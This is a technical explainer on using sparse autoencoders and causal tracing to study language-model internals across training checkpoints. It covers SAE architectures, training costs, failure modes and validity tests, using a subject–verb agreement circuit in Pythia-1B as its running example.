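# Sparse autoencoders and causal tracing as measurements of a model's internals during training

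## What the two methods measure inside a model

Sparse autoencoders and causal tracing are two standard tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that splits an internal state of a language model into a short list of active parts, some of which a person can name. In causal tracing, a researcher replaces internal states one at a time and records how the output changes.

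Researchers mostly use these tools on finished models. They can also apply them to copies of a model saved during training, to find out when the model learned something and what changed inside it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares this use to embryology and the study of finished models to anatomy.

### One prompt through a transformer

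After the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that relied on the last word or two would continue with "is", because the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into steps: recognise and store whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and raise the score of the matching verb form there.

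A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Here every word is one token, so "The" sits at position 0, "keys" at position 1 and "cabinet" at position 4. The model looks up a vector for each token. In Pythia-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, that vector has 2,048 numbers. It then passes through 16 layers. Each layer computes two updates at every position and adds them to what was there:

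$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running sum after layer $\ell$, called the residual stream, $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention block, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Any such vector, at one layer and one token position, is an activation. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, the final vector at a position equals the starting vector plus the contribution of each block.

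An attention block in Pythia-1B consists of eight heads. Each head computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions, so any information position 4 holds about "keys" came through a head. An MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the 2,048 numbers to 8,192, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down to 2,048. Each of the 8,192 intermediate numbers is a neuron.

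After the last layer comes the readout, or unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The score of a token, its logit, is the dot product $h \cdot w_v$ of the final hidden state with that row, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the running example one quantity is enough:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})} = h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

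The normalising term of the softmax is the same for both words, so it cancels. If the difference is positive, the model gets this item right. The score depends on the hidden state and the readout, and training changes both.

In the finished Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues traced how information about whether the subject was singular or plural moves along this route. Ten neurons at position 1, in layers 1 to 12, carry the information forward and fire strongly on plural subjects. Head 7 of layer 13 (L13 H7) brings it to position 4. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 then raise or lower the verb scores. When the team gave these 18 neurons and one head the values they take in the sentence with the other subject ("key" for "keys"), the verb preference moved 83% as far as it does when the subject itself changes. A subset of components that carries out a task in this way is called a circuit. The team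 stresses that this circuit is incomplete. Another head, L15 H2, and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal, and the team picked and pruned the set partly by hand.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Autoencoders are needed because many neurons, unlike those ten plural detectors, respond to several kinds of input, a property usually called polysemanticity. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes, as an illustration, a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. When such a neuron fires, it is hard to tell which of these it is responding to.

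The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. The features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they share dimensions. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the model's state with that feature's vector. When only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and discarding negative values recovers the right answer. When two are present, their readings drop to ½, and when all three are present, every reading is zero. This packing therefore works as long as few features are active at a time. Each of the two axes, which represent neurons, contributes to more than one feature.

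The case against reading single coordinates is even stronger in the residual stream. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes some meaning. No such operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect a feature to line up with one of them.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons, and that dictionary methods such as SAEs can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. The assumption that features are directions also has known exceptions, since some models encode a property in a vector's length, regardless of its direction. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B shows that plain neurons work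 well for some tasks, but autoencoders are still useful in practice because nobody knows in advance which tasks those are.

### Features and latents

Features and latents are different things, though the literature often calls them by the same name. A feature is a property of the input that the language model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing the feature should change the associated behaviour. A latent is one unit of an autoencoder, a network that a researcher trained afterwards to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. The claim that a latent matches a feature needs evidence.

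A readable label is weak evidence that a model has learned the feature it describes. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes latents from a model at step 0, before any training. One of them fires on the prefix "App", in words such as "Apparatus" and "Appassionata". Its label scored 0.893 on an automated measure of how well it fits where the latent fires, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even without training, each token enters the network with its own vector, random weights pass along some trace of that vector, and an autoencoder can pick out the trace. The latent can therefore describe the input correctly without being evidence that the model learned anything.

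### Description and intervention

For the running example, an SAE applied at position 1 returns a list: these few latents are active, with these strengths. One of them may fire on plural nouns in general. The researcher did not have to guess beforehand that number would matter, which is the great attraction of the method. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports such a decomposition for subject–verb agreement, with latents that detect the number of the subject in early layers and, in later layers, latents that fire on anything predictive of a particular verb ending. The list by itself is correlational, though. The plural latent could be active while the choice of verb runs through something else entirely. (The circuits in that work rest on interventions as well.)

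Causal tracing measures how much an internal state affects the output. The researcher takes a run on a corrupted prompt, restores one internal state from the clean run, and measures how far the score of "are" recovers. This recovery is the state's indirect effect. A large effect at position 1 in layer 5 means that this state matters for the verb. What the effect shows about the state's contents depends mostly on the choice of prompts. If the two prompts differ only in "key" versus "keys", any state that has an effect must carry the difference between those two words. If the corruption scrambles the subject completely, the effect could come from grammatical number, the meaning of the noun, or the presence of a noun.

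Kendiukhov describes the change as a move from asking whether some information is present to asking whether a component contributes to a behaviour. Researchers can also combine the methods by switching off one of the latents an SAE has found and checking whether the verb changes.

### How finely each method can look

A model can be divided into units of very different sizes, and smaller units are far more numerous. The counts below are calculated from the dimensions of Pythia-1B and the five tokens of the prompt.

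| Unit | Candidates for this prompt | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | 80 | Usual input of an SAE; convenient unit for a trace |
| Attention head at one position | 640 | Traces that follow information between positions |
| MLP neuron at one position | 655,360 | Can be read or replaced singly; often polysemantic |
| Direction in activation space | Unlimited | An SAE reduces them to a finite dictionary |

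An SAE separates activations into fine-grained directions, but only at the one place in the network it was trained for, such as the residual stream after layer 8. It decomposes each token position separately, and its output does not include the route by which the information arrived. A trace can target any unit in the table, but this requires separate runs or an approximation. As Mueller and colleagues note, all information passes through a full layer, so replacing a whole layer at every position gives exactly the output of the other prompt. Because this works for every layer, the experiment is uninformative. Smaller units are more informative, but units found by optimisation, such as SAE directions, may contain something that was not in the model.

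### Training step as a further axis

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and each step overwrites the previous weights. To study learning, researchers therefore have to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They can run a checkpoint like any other model, so they can repeat every measurement in the table at each checkpoint to see how it changes.

Few groups can afford to train a language model just to study how it learns, so public suites of checkpoints are important. EleutherAI's Pythia models come in a range of sizes, with intermediate checkpoints and a publicly available training corpus, the Pile. Some Pythia models also have extra runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training; Yao and colleagues used ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a second open family. *Learning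 to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 checkpoints from each of several Pythia models and 32 from OLMo-2-7B, whose architecture, tokenizer and training recipe all differ from Pythia's. A pattern that appears in both families is less likely to be a quirk of one recipe. All of these models are small by current standards, so results from them may not hold for larger ones.

The gap between saved checkpoints also limits the resolution in time. Yao and colleagues counted an agreement item as correct only if the model chose both "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", so a model that always answers "is" scores 0%, not 50%. At step 512, none of their models reached 2%. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B scored 99.0%. With a checkpoint only every 10,000 steps, the suite would have missed the transition between failing the task and performing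 it.

### Three demands on a measurement

A measurement has to give the same result when repeated. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds will learn partly different dictionaries, as He and colleagues note. If a latent for plural nouns appears in only one of them, its absence at some checkpoint is weak evidence that the model does not represent plural nouns at that point. Causal tracing involves no training, but its result can vary with the sample of prompts and with how the researcher corrupts them. Repeating either measurement on one model tests only the method. Testing whether a finding holds beyond a single training run requires training the model again.

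A method also has to measure what researchers say it measures. The "App" latent fails this requirement if it is used as a sign of learning, and the remedy is a control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies one to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from activations. It compares the probe for agreement with a second probe trained on control labels and reports the difference in accuracy, so that the classifier's own capacity to fit labels does not count as knowledge in the model. Causal traces have a different weakness, which is their dependence on the readout. He and colleagues found that at step 1,000, Pythia-1B's hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" gives "is" the higher score under that step's readout but "are" the higher score under the final readout. A wrong answer at that checkpoint is therefore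 poor evidence that the state lacks the subject's grammatical number.

Finally, readings from different checkpoints have to be comparable, which is the hardest of the three requirements to meet. Barez and colleagues explain that representations at two checkpoints may use different coordinates, and that an SAE or probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. Training a new SAE for each checkpoint avoids that loss, but then latent 512 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 512 in the next. In causal tracing, L13 H7 refers to the same attention head at every step, but its function can change. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. L13 H7 became the most important head only by step 18,000, long after the model had learned to answer correctly.

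## How to train a sparse autoencoder and read its output

To follow a model through training, a researcher trains either a separate SAE at each checkpoint or a crosscoder, a variant with one dictionary shared by several checkpoints. In both cases, the basic steps are to choose a site, collect activations there, set the size and sparsity of the dictionary, train it, and work out what the latents respond to.

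### Choosing a site and collecting activations

A site is a layer together with one of the vectors the model computes there: the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) chose the residual stream late in the network, where they expected many features but not yet a state specialised for predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small they used layer 8, three-quarters of the way through. The same fraction of Pythia-1B falls at about layer 12, which suits the running example because it comes before L13 H7 moves the subject's number to position 4.

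Trained SAEs are already available for some models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for several Qwen models. These suites are for finished models, so anyone who wants to study intermediate checkpoints has to train their own SAEs.

Collecting activations means running a large body of text through the frozen language model and recording the vector at the chosen site for every token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, cuts the Pile into sequences of 128 tokens and records the 512 numbers that Pythia-70M computes at each position after layer 3. The SAE receives only these vectors, not the text, but sequence length still matters because it limits how much context a vector can reflect. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens,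 which is more than the five needed for "The keys to the cabinet", but they thought it might be too short for the most interesting behaviour.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent values $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

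If $x$ has $d$ numbers and the dictionary has $m$ latents, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows, and multiplying it by the input gives one reading per latent. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts these readings, and the function $\sigma$ then sets most of them to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $m$ columns, and column $i$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of latent $i$. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant part of every reconstruction (some implementations do not subtract it in the encoder). The reconstruction is therefore $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where only the active latents contribute to the sum over $i$.

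Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors by gradient descent. In the original version the loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values because they are never negative. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE trades for smaller and fewer latent values.

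Rescaling a latent can lower its penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, dividing its encoder row and bias by ten and multiplying its decoder direction by ten cuts the penalty to a tenth. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes two ways to prevent this. One resets every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. The other multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that rescaling the latent no longer changes its penalty.

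The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations double in length, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ has less effect. A $\lambda$ tuned at one checkpoint can therefore be too small at a later one with longer activations. Gao and colleagues avoided this by scaling every activation to length 1, but this also discards any information in the length.

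L0 and explained variance summarise the result. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's mean squared error to the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than guessing the average.

### Two exact decompositions of one activation

Even a perfect reconstruction leaves open which latents the SAE should use. Take the two-dimensional activation $x = (2.2, 1.6)$, no biases, and a dictionary of three directions of length 1: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

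$$2.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2 = (2.2,\ 1.6)$$

$$1\,d_1 + 2\,d_3 = (1 + 1.2,\ 1.6) = (2.2,\ 1.6)$$

Both sums are exact and use two latents, so they have the same reconstruction error and L0. The L1 norm is 2.2 + 1.6 = 3.8 for the first and 1 + 2 = 3.0 for the second, so with an L1 penalty the second has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. Mixtures of the two are also exact. For any $c$ between 0 and 2, the coefficients $2.2 - 0.6c$, $1.6 - 0.8c$ and $c$ reconstruct $x$ with an L1 norm of $3.8 - 0.4c$. An L0 penalty rules out these mixtures because they use three latents, but it leaves the two original sums tied.

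So the penalty selects the description it penalizes less, whether or not the language model uses that description. If the model had built this activation by adding 2.2 units of one feature along $d_1$ and 1.6 units of another along $d_2$, the L1 penalty would still favour the wrong pair. Training can also move the directions. A single latent whose direction points straight at (2.2, 1.6) could represent the activation alone, with an L1 penalty of about 2.72. If the combination is common, L1 and L0 penalties both favour one latent for the combination over separate latents for its parts.

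The encoder computes all readings in one pass instead of searching for the sum of directions with the lowest penalty on each input. If its rows were copies of the decoder directions, the readings for $x$ would be 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, and decoding all three would give (3.76, 3.68), which is far longer than $x$. The rows therefore have to correct for the overlap between directions. The rows (1, −0.75) for the first latent and (0, 1.25) for the third give the required readings of 1 and 2, provided that the second latent stays off. As a result, a latent's encoder row can differ substantially from its decoder direction.

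### Ways to keep most latents off

Most SAE variants keep the linear encoder and decoder and change only how they enforce sparsity. In the table, $B$ is the number of tokens in a training batch.

| Variant | What $\sigma$ does | Change to the loss | Control over L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Sets negative readings to zero | Adds $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ | Indirect, through $\lambda$ |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest readings for each token | No sparsity penalty | Exactly $k$ per token |
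| BatchTopK | Keeps the $B \times k$ largest readings in the batch | No sparsity penalty | $k$ on average |
| JumpReLU | Sets readings below a learned threshold $\theta_i$ to zero | Adds $\lambda$ times the number of active latents | Indirect, through $\lambda$ |
| Matryoshka | Any of the above | Adds the errors of partial reconstructions | As for the chosen $\sigma$ |

ReLU with an L1 penalty is the simplest to train, since the penalty has a useful gradient wherever a latent is active. Its weakness, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, is that the same threshold affects both whether a latent is active and how large its value is. Suppose a latent's value before the ReLU is 0.3 when its feature is absent, because of interference from other features, and 2 when the feature is present. A bias of −0.5 removes the false activation but also lowers the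 true one to 1.5. Multiplying by 4/3 restores the 2, but a true value of 3 then becomes 3.33. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 0.5 turns 0.3 into 0 and leaves 2 and 3 unchanged.

TopK removes the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructs better than ReLU at the same L0, and that the margin grows with the size of the dictionary. It also lets the researcher choose L0 in advance, but every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to describe.

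BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing the total number of active latents across a batch, so the number can vary between tokens. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that it ranged from one to more than 80 per token. The low counts were mostly for the marker that opens each text, where the activation contains little information. Their SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch. It is estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. Without this step, as Barez and colleagues note, whether a latent fires on one text would depend on the other texts in the batch.

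JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, and gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. These thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually switches no latent on or off, so the loss on a given batch has zero gradient with respect to it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, observed that the loss averaged over all possible inputs does change smoothly. They estimate its slope from the readings in a narrow window around the threshold, comparing the error that dropping those readings would add with the penalty $\lambda$ that it would remove. On the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK. But L0 can't be known from $\lambda$ before training, so reaching a target L0 takes several training runs. The BatchTopK experiments on Gemma-2-2B used penalties of 0.02, 0.005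 and 0.001 to get near 16, 32 and 64 active latents.

The Matryoshka variant, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the reconstruction term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m' \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m'} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{m'}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m'$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of increasing sizes that ends with the full dictionary. The early latents have to reconstruct the input reasonably well without the later ones, which pushes them towards general properties such as "plural noun", while later latents can specialise. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to counter absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. The trade-off is slightly worse reconstruction.

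Researchers also combine these designs. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU with a penalty on L0, another penalty on latents that fire too often, and a Matryoshka loss. TopK and BatchTopK are practical for a series of checkpoints because they can keep L0 the same at each one without tuning. A constant L0 may not be appropriate, though, since a model may represent more features at once as it learns.

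### A realistic configuration and its cost

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give a full recipe at a realistic scale in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the activations. They trained on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in sequences of 512 tokens. They used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0002 and about 4,100 tokens per step, for roughly 122,000 steps. Training one SAE took about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At an L0 of 160, their JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance.

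The two weight matrices of such an SAE contain about 340 million parameters, a noticeable fraction of the language model's size. Storing the training activations in 16-bit precision would take 2.3 terabytes, so it is easier to compute them in batches while the SAE trains. The team also trained each variant at five values of L0, from 80 to 320, which took 60 GPU-hours per variant, or 12 per SAE. At that rate, training one SAE for each of 32 checkpoints, the number that He and colleagues used per model, would take 384 GPU-hours for a single layer and a single L0.

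Smaller runs are common. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports training a JumpReLU SAE with eight latents per dimension on 123 million tokens in about three hours on one H100, a newer processor. A wider dictionary needs more data as well as more computation per token. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as $m^{0.6}$, where $m$ is the dictionary width. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.5 times the tokens and, with twice the computation per token, about three times the total computation.

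The explained variance at a given L0 depends on the model. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with the same setup. Without their modification, raising L0 from 20 to 160 increased explained variance from 72% to 88% on Pythia and from 54% to 70% on Gemma. An L0 or width that works for one model is only a starting guess for another.

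### Reading the latents

A trained SAE's latents are numbered but not named, so the usual first step is to run a large corpus through the model and the encoder, record where each latent fires, and read the passages where its value is highest. For the running example, a quicker way to find candidates is to compare "The keys to the cabinet" with "The key to the cabinet" and list the latents whose values at position 1 differ. The corpus then shows whether a candidate responds to plural nouns in general or just to "keys".

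Nobody can read the passages for all 73,728 latents, so language models write most of the labels. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of a latent's top passages and asked for a short description. They assembled 100 new passages, 50 on which the latent fires at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it does not. A second GPT-4o-mini, given only the description, predicted which passages the latent fires on, and its accuracy is the label's score.

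This procedure favours labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues recall a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored highly. Random passages seldom contain the word "stop", so testing on them rarely reveals that the label is too broad. A better test adds near misses, which for a supposed plural-subject latent would be singular subjects, plural nouns that are not subjects, and singular words ending in "s". It also helps to include passages on which the latent fires weakly, because the top passages may show only its most extreme use.

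A label of this kind describes when a latent fires. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study how a latent affects the model's computation, starting from the weights alone. The dot product of a latent's decoder direction with each row of the readout shows which output tokens the latent promotes, ignoring the model's final normalisation. In the running example, $d_i \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$ shows how strongly latent $i$ favours "are" over "is". Similarly, the dot product of the encoder row with each input token's vector shows which words switch the latent on.

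Whether a latent's input tokens or output tokens are informative depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with eight billion parameters, almost no early-layer latents promoted a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. For input tokens the pattern was reversed. The decoder projection will also miss the influence of a plural latent at position 1 on the verb, because that influence reaches the verb only through an attention head.

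In that case, the researcher can ablate the latent by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream where the latent is active, running the remaining layers, and comparing the output with that of the normal run. Subtracting only this term is better than replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction, because the reconstruction error would also change the output. Liu and Deng tested latents whose weights pointed to a particular output token. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the sweep, removing such a latent changed that token's logit more than removing a comparison latent of matched strength. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. This is good evidence that the weights predict the effect of latents tied to an output token, but it does not extend to the many latents without one.

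### Faults that show up in training

Some latents die, meaning that they are zero on every input. The reconstruction error then gives them no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive them. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. When many latents die, the dictionary is much smaller than its nominal width, and the computation spent on the dead latents is wasted.

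Several methods reduce the number of dead latents. In resampling, the researcher periodically restarts them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* resets a dead latent's decoder direction using the largest reconstruction error in the current batch. An auxiliary loss works continuously. It trains the dead latents with the highest readings, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct what the live latents missed, and adds their error to the main loss with a small weight. Gao and colleagues combined this loss with an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder, and only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million trained on GPT-4. Brzozowski and Chung force the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1, as it does for the first and third latents in the two-dimensional example. About 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents, and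 the constraint reduced this to nearly zero on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how long the researcher waits for it to fire. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that dead latents became more common at a low L0 even with an auxiliary loss, and that many of them still fired, but very rarely. The fractions of dead latents at two checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the researcher used the same waiting period and the same text for both.

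The L1 penalty causes shrinkage. Suppose an activation is $2\,d_3$ and only latent 3 is active. The loss is then $(2 - z_3)^2 + \lambda z_3$, which is smallest at $z_3 = 2 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE gives 1.8 instead of 2. Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in real SAEs by fixing which latents were active and then searching for the values that reconstruct best. The values went up on average in ReLU SAEs but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs. Switching to TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU avoids the problem. It is also largely avoided by p-annealing, which keeps the ReLU but gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active latents. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, p-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead.

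A badly set L0 is harder to notice, because the usual training curves can look better when L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features that tended to occur with its own. Yet this incorrect dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features at the same L0. When too few latents can be active to cover every feature present, blending features that occur together gives a better reconstruction. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned some mixtures, but many latents remained correct.

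Nobody knows how many features are active at a time in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several values of L0 and computing the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions for each. Latents that have absorbed parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest near the right L0. This held in the artificial data, and on Gemma-2-2B the minimum coincided with the L0 at which single latents best predicted known labels. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0 by this standard. The argument assumes that the model's features are nearly orthogonal directions with a definite number active at a time, which has not been established for real models.

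They also found that an SAE recovers better from starting training with too high an L0 than with too low a one. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many of its mixtures. It is therefore safer to start high when the right L0 is unknown.

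## How to test whether the features are real

A dictionary can have few dead latents and a sensible L0 and still describe activations in terms the model does not use. The weakest tests check only how well the latents rebuild the activation. Stronger ones check whether a reader can label the latents, whether single latents pick out known concepts, and whether editing them changes the model's output as intended. Since 2025, researchers have also run these tests on SAEs that had little or no chance of finding learned features, and many scores barely dropped.

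### Rebuilding the activation

Explained variance is the easiest check to run. A low value means the latents miss much of the activation, so a feature with no latent may still be present in the model. A high value is less informative because the score weights each direction by its variance. An SAE can lose a small component that determines whether the model predicts "are" or "is" and still score almost the same.

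Researchers can check whether the missing part matters by splicing the reconstruction into the model. They replace the activation with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The usual score compares this damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

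Here $L$ is the model's normal loss. If $L$ is 3.0, and the loss rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and to 11 with zeros, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.2/8 = 97.5% of the loss. This score is close to 100% only because zeroing a layer raises the loss so much. The loss is also an average over all tokens, and few of them are verbs that have to agree with a distant subject.

Both scores can be high when the directions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations in the revised version of their February 2026 paper, which is on the ICML 2026 programme. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them. Their SAEs had the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the nearest decoder direction.

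When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a second version, the frequencies had a long tail, as they do in real text, ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four architectures explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

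These results look much worse than those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose SAE recovered all 50 features once its L0 was right. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier synthetic tests typically used dictionaries only about twice as wide as the activations, which makes recovery easier. Their dictionary was 32 times as wide, a common ratio in practice. Their features occurred independently, unlike those of a real model. But TopK also ranked first among the same four architectures on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated.

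### Labels, and SAEs on untrained models

A high automatic interpretability score for a latent's label shows that the latent has a describable pattern, but not whether that pattern comes from training or was already in the text.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues separated the two in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

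- the trained model;
- the checkpoint at step 0, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original embedding and readout matrices left in place;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that the same word never has the same input vector twice.

The TopK SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active per token. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a label for each latent. The same model then used the label to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones where the latent fires. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

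On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomised models overlapped. Only the version with fresh vectors fell to near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results. The label score was also insensitive to SAE quality. A deliberately poor SAE on Pythia-1B, with two latents per dimension and four active, was clearly worse at reconstruction but scored about as well on labels.

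Explained variance was also mostly closer between the trained and randomised models than between either of them and the fresh-vector version. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a randomised model predicts badly whether it receives the original activation or the reconstruction. For the same reason, the score is useless at step 0 of training and doubtful shortly after.

One measurement did separate trained from random weights. For each latent, the team computed how widely its activation spreads over different tokens:

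$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in its top passages. A latent that fires only on "keys" has an entropy $H$ of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on "keys", "dogs", "cars" and "children" has 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. High entropy alone is weak evidence that a feature is real, because the fresh-vector version also had high entropy, with labels that did not fit. In the trained model, some latents had both high entropy and an accurate label.

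The result undermines the average label score as evidence of learning. It does not imply that SAEs find no learned features in trained models, a reading the team explicitly rejects. In a study of training, a latent for the single word "keys" is as weak a sign of learning as the "App" latent. A latent that fires on many kinds of plural nouns is much better evidence, because random vectors give those words nothing in common.

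### Looking for a known concept

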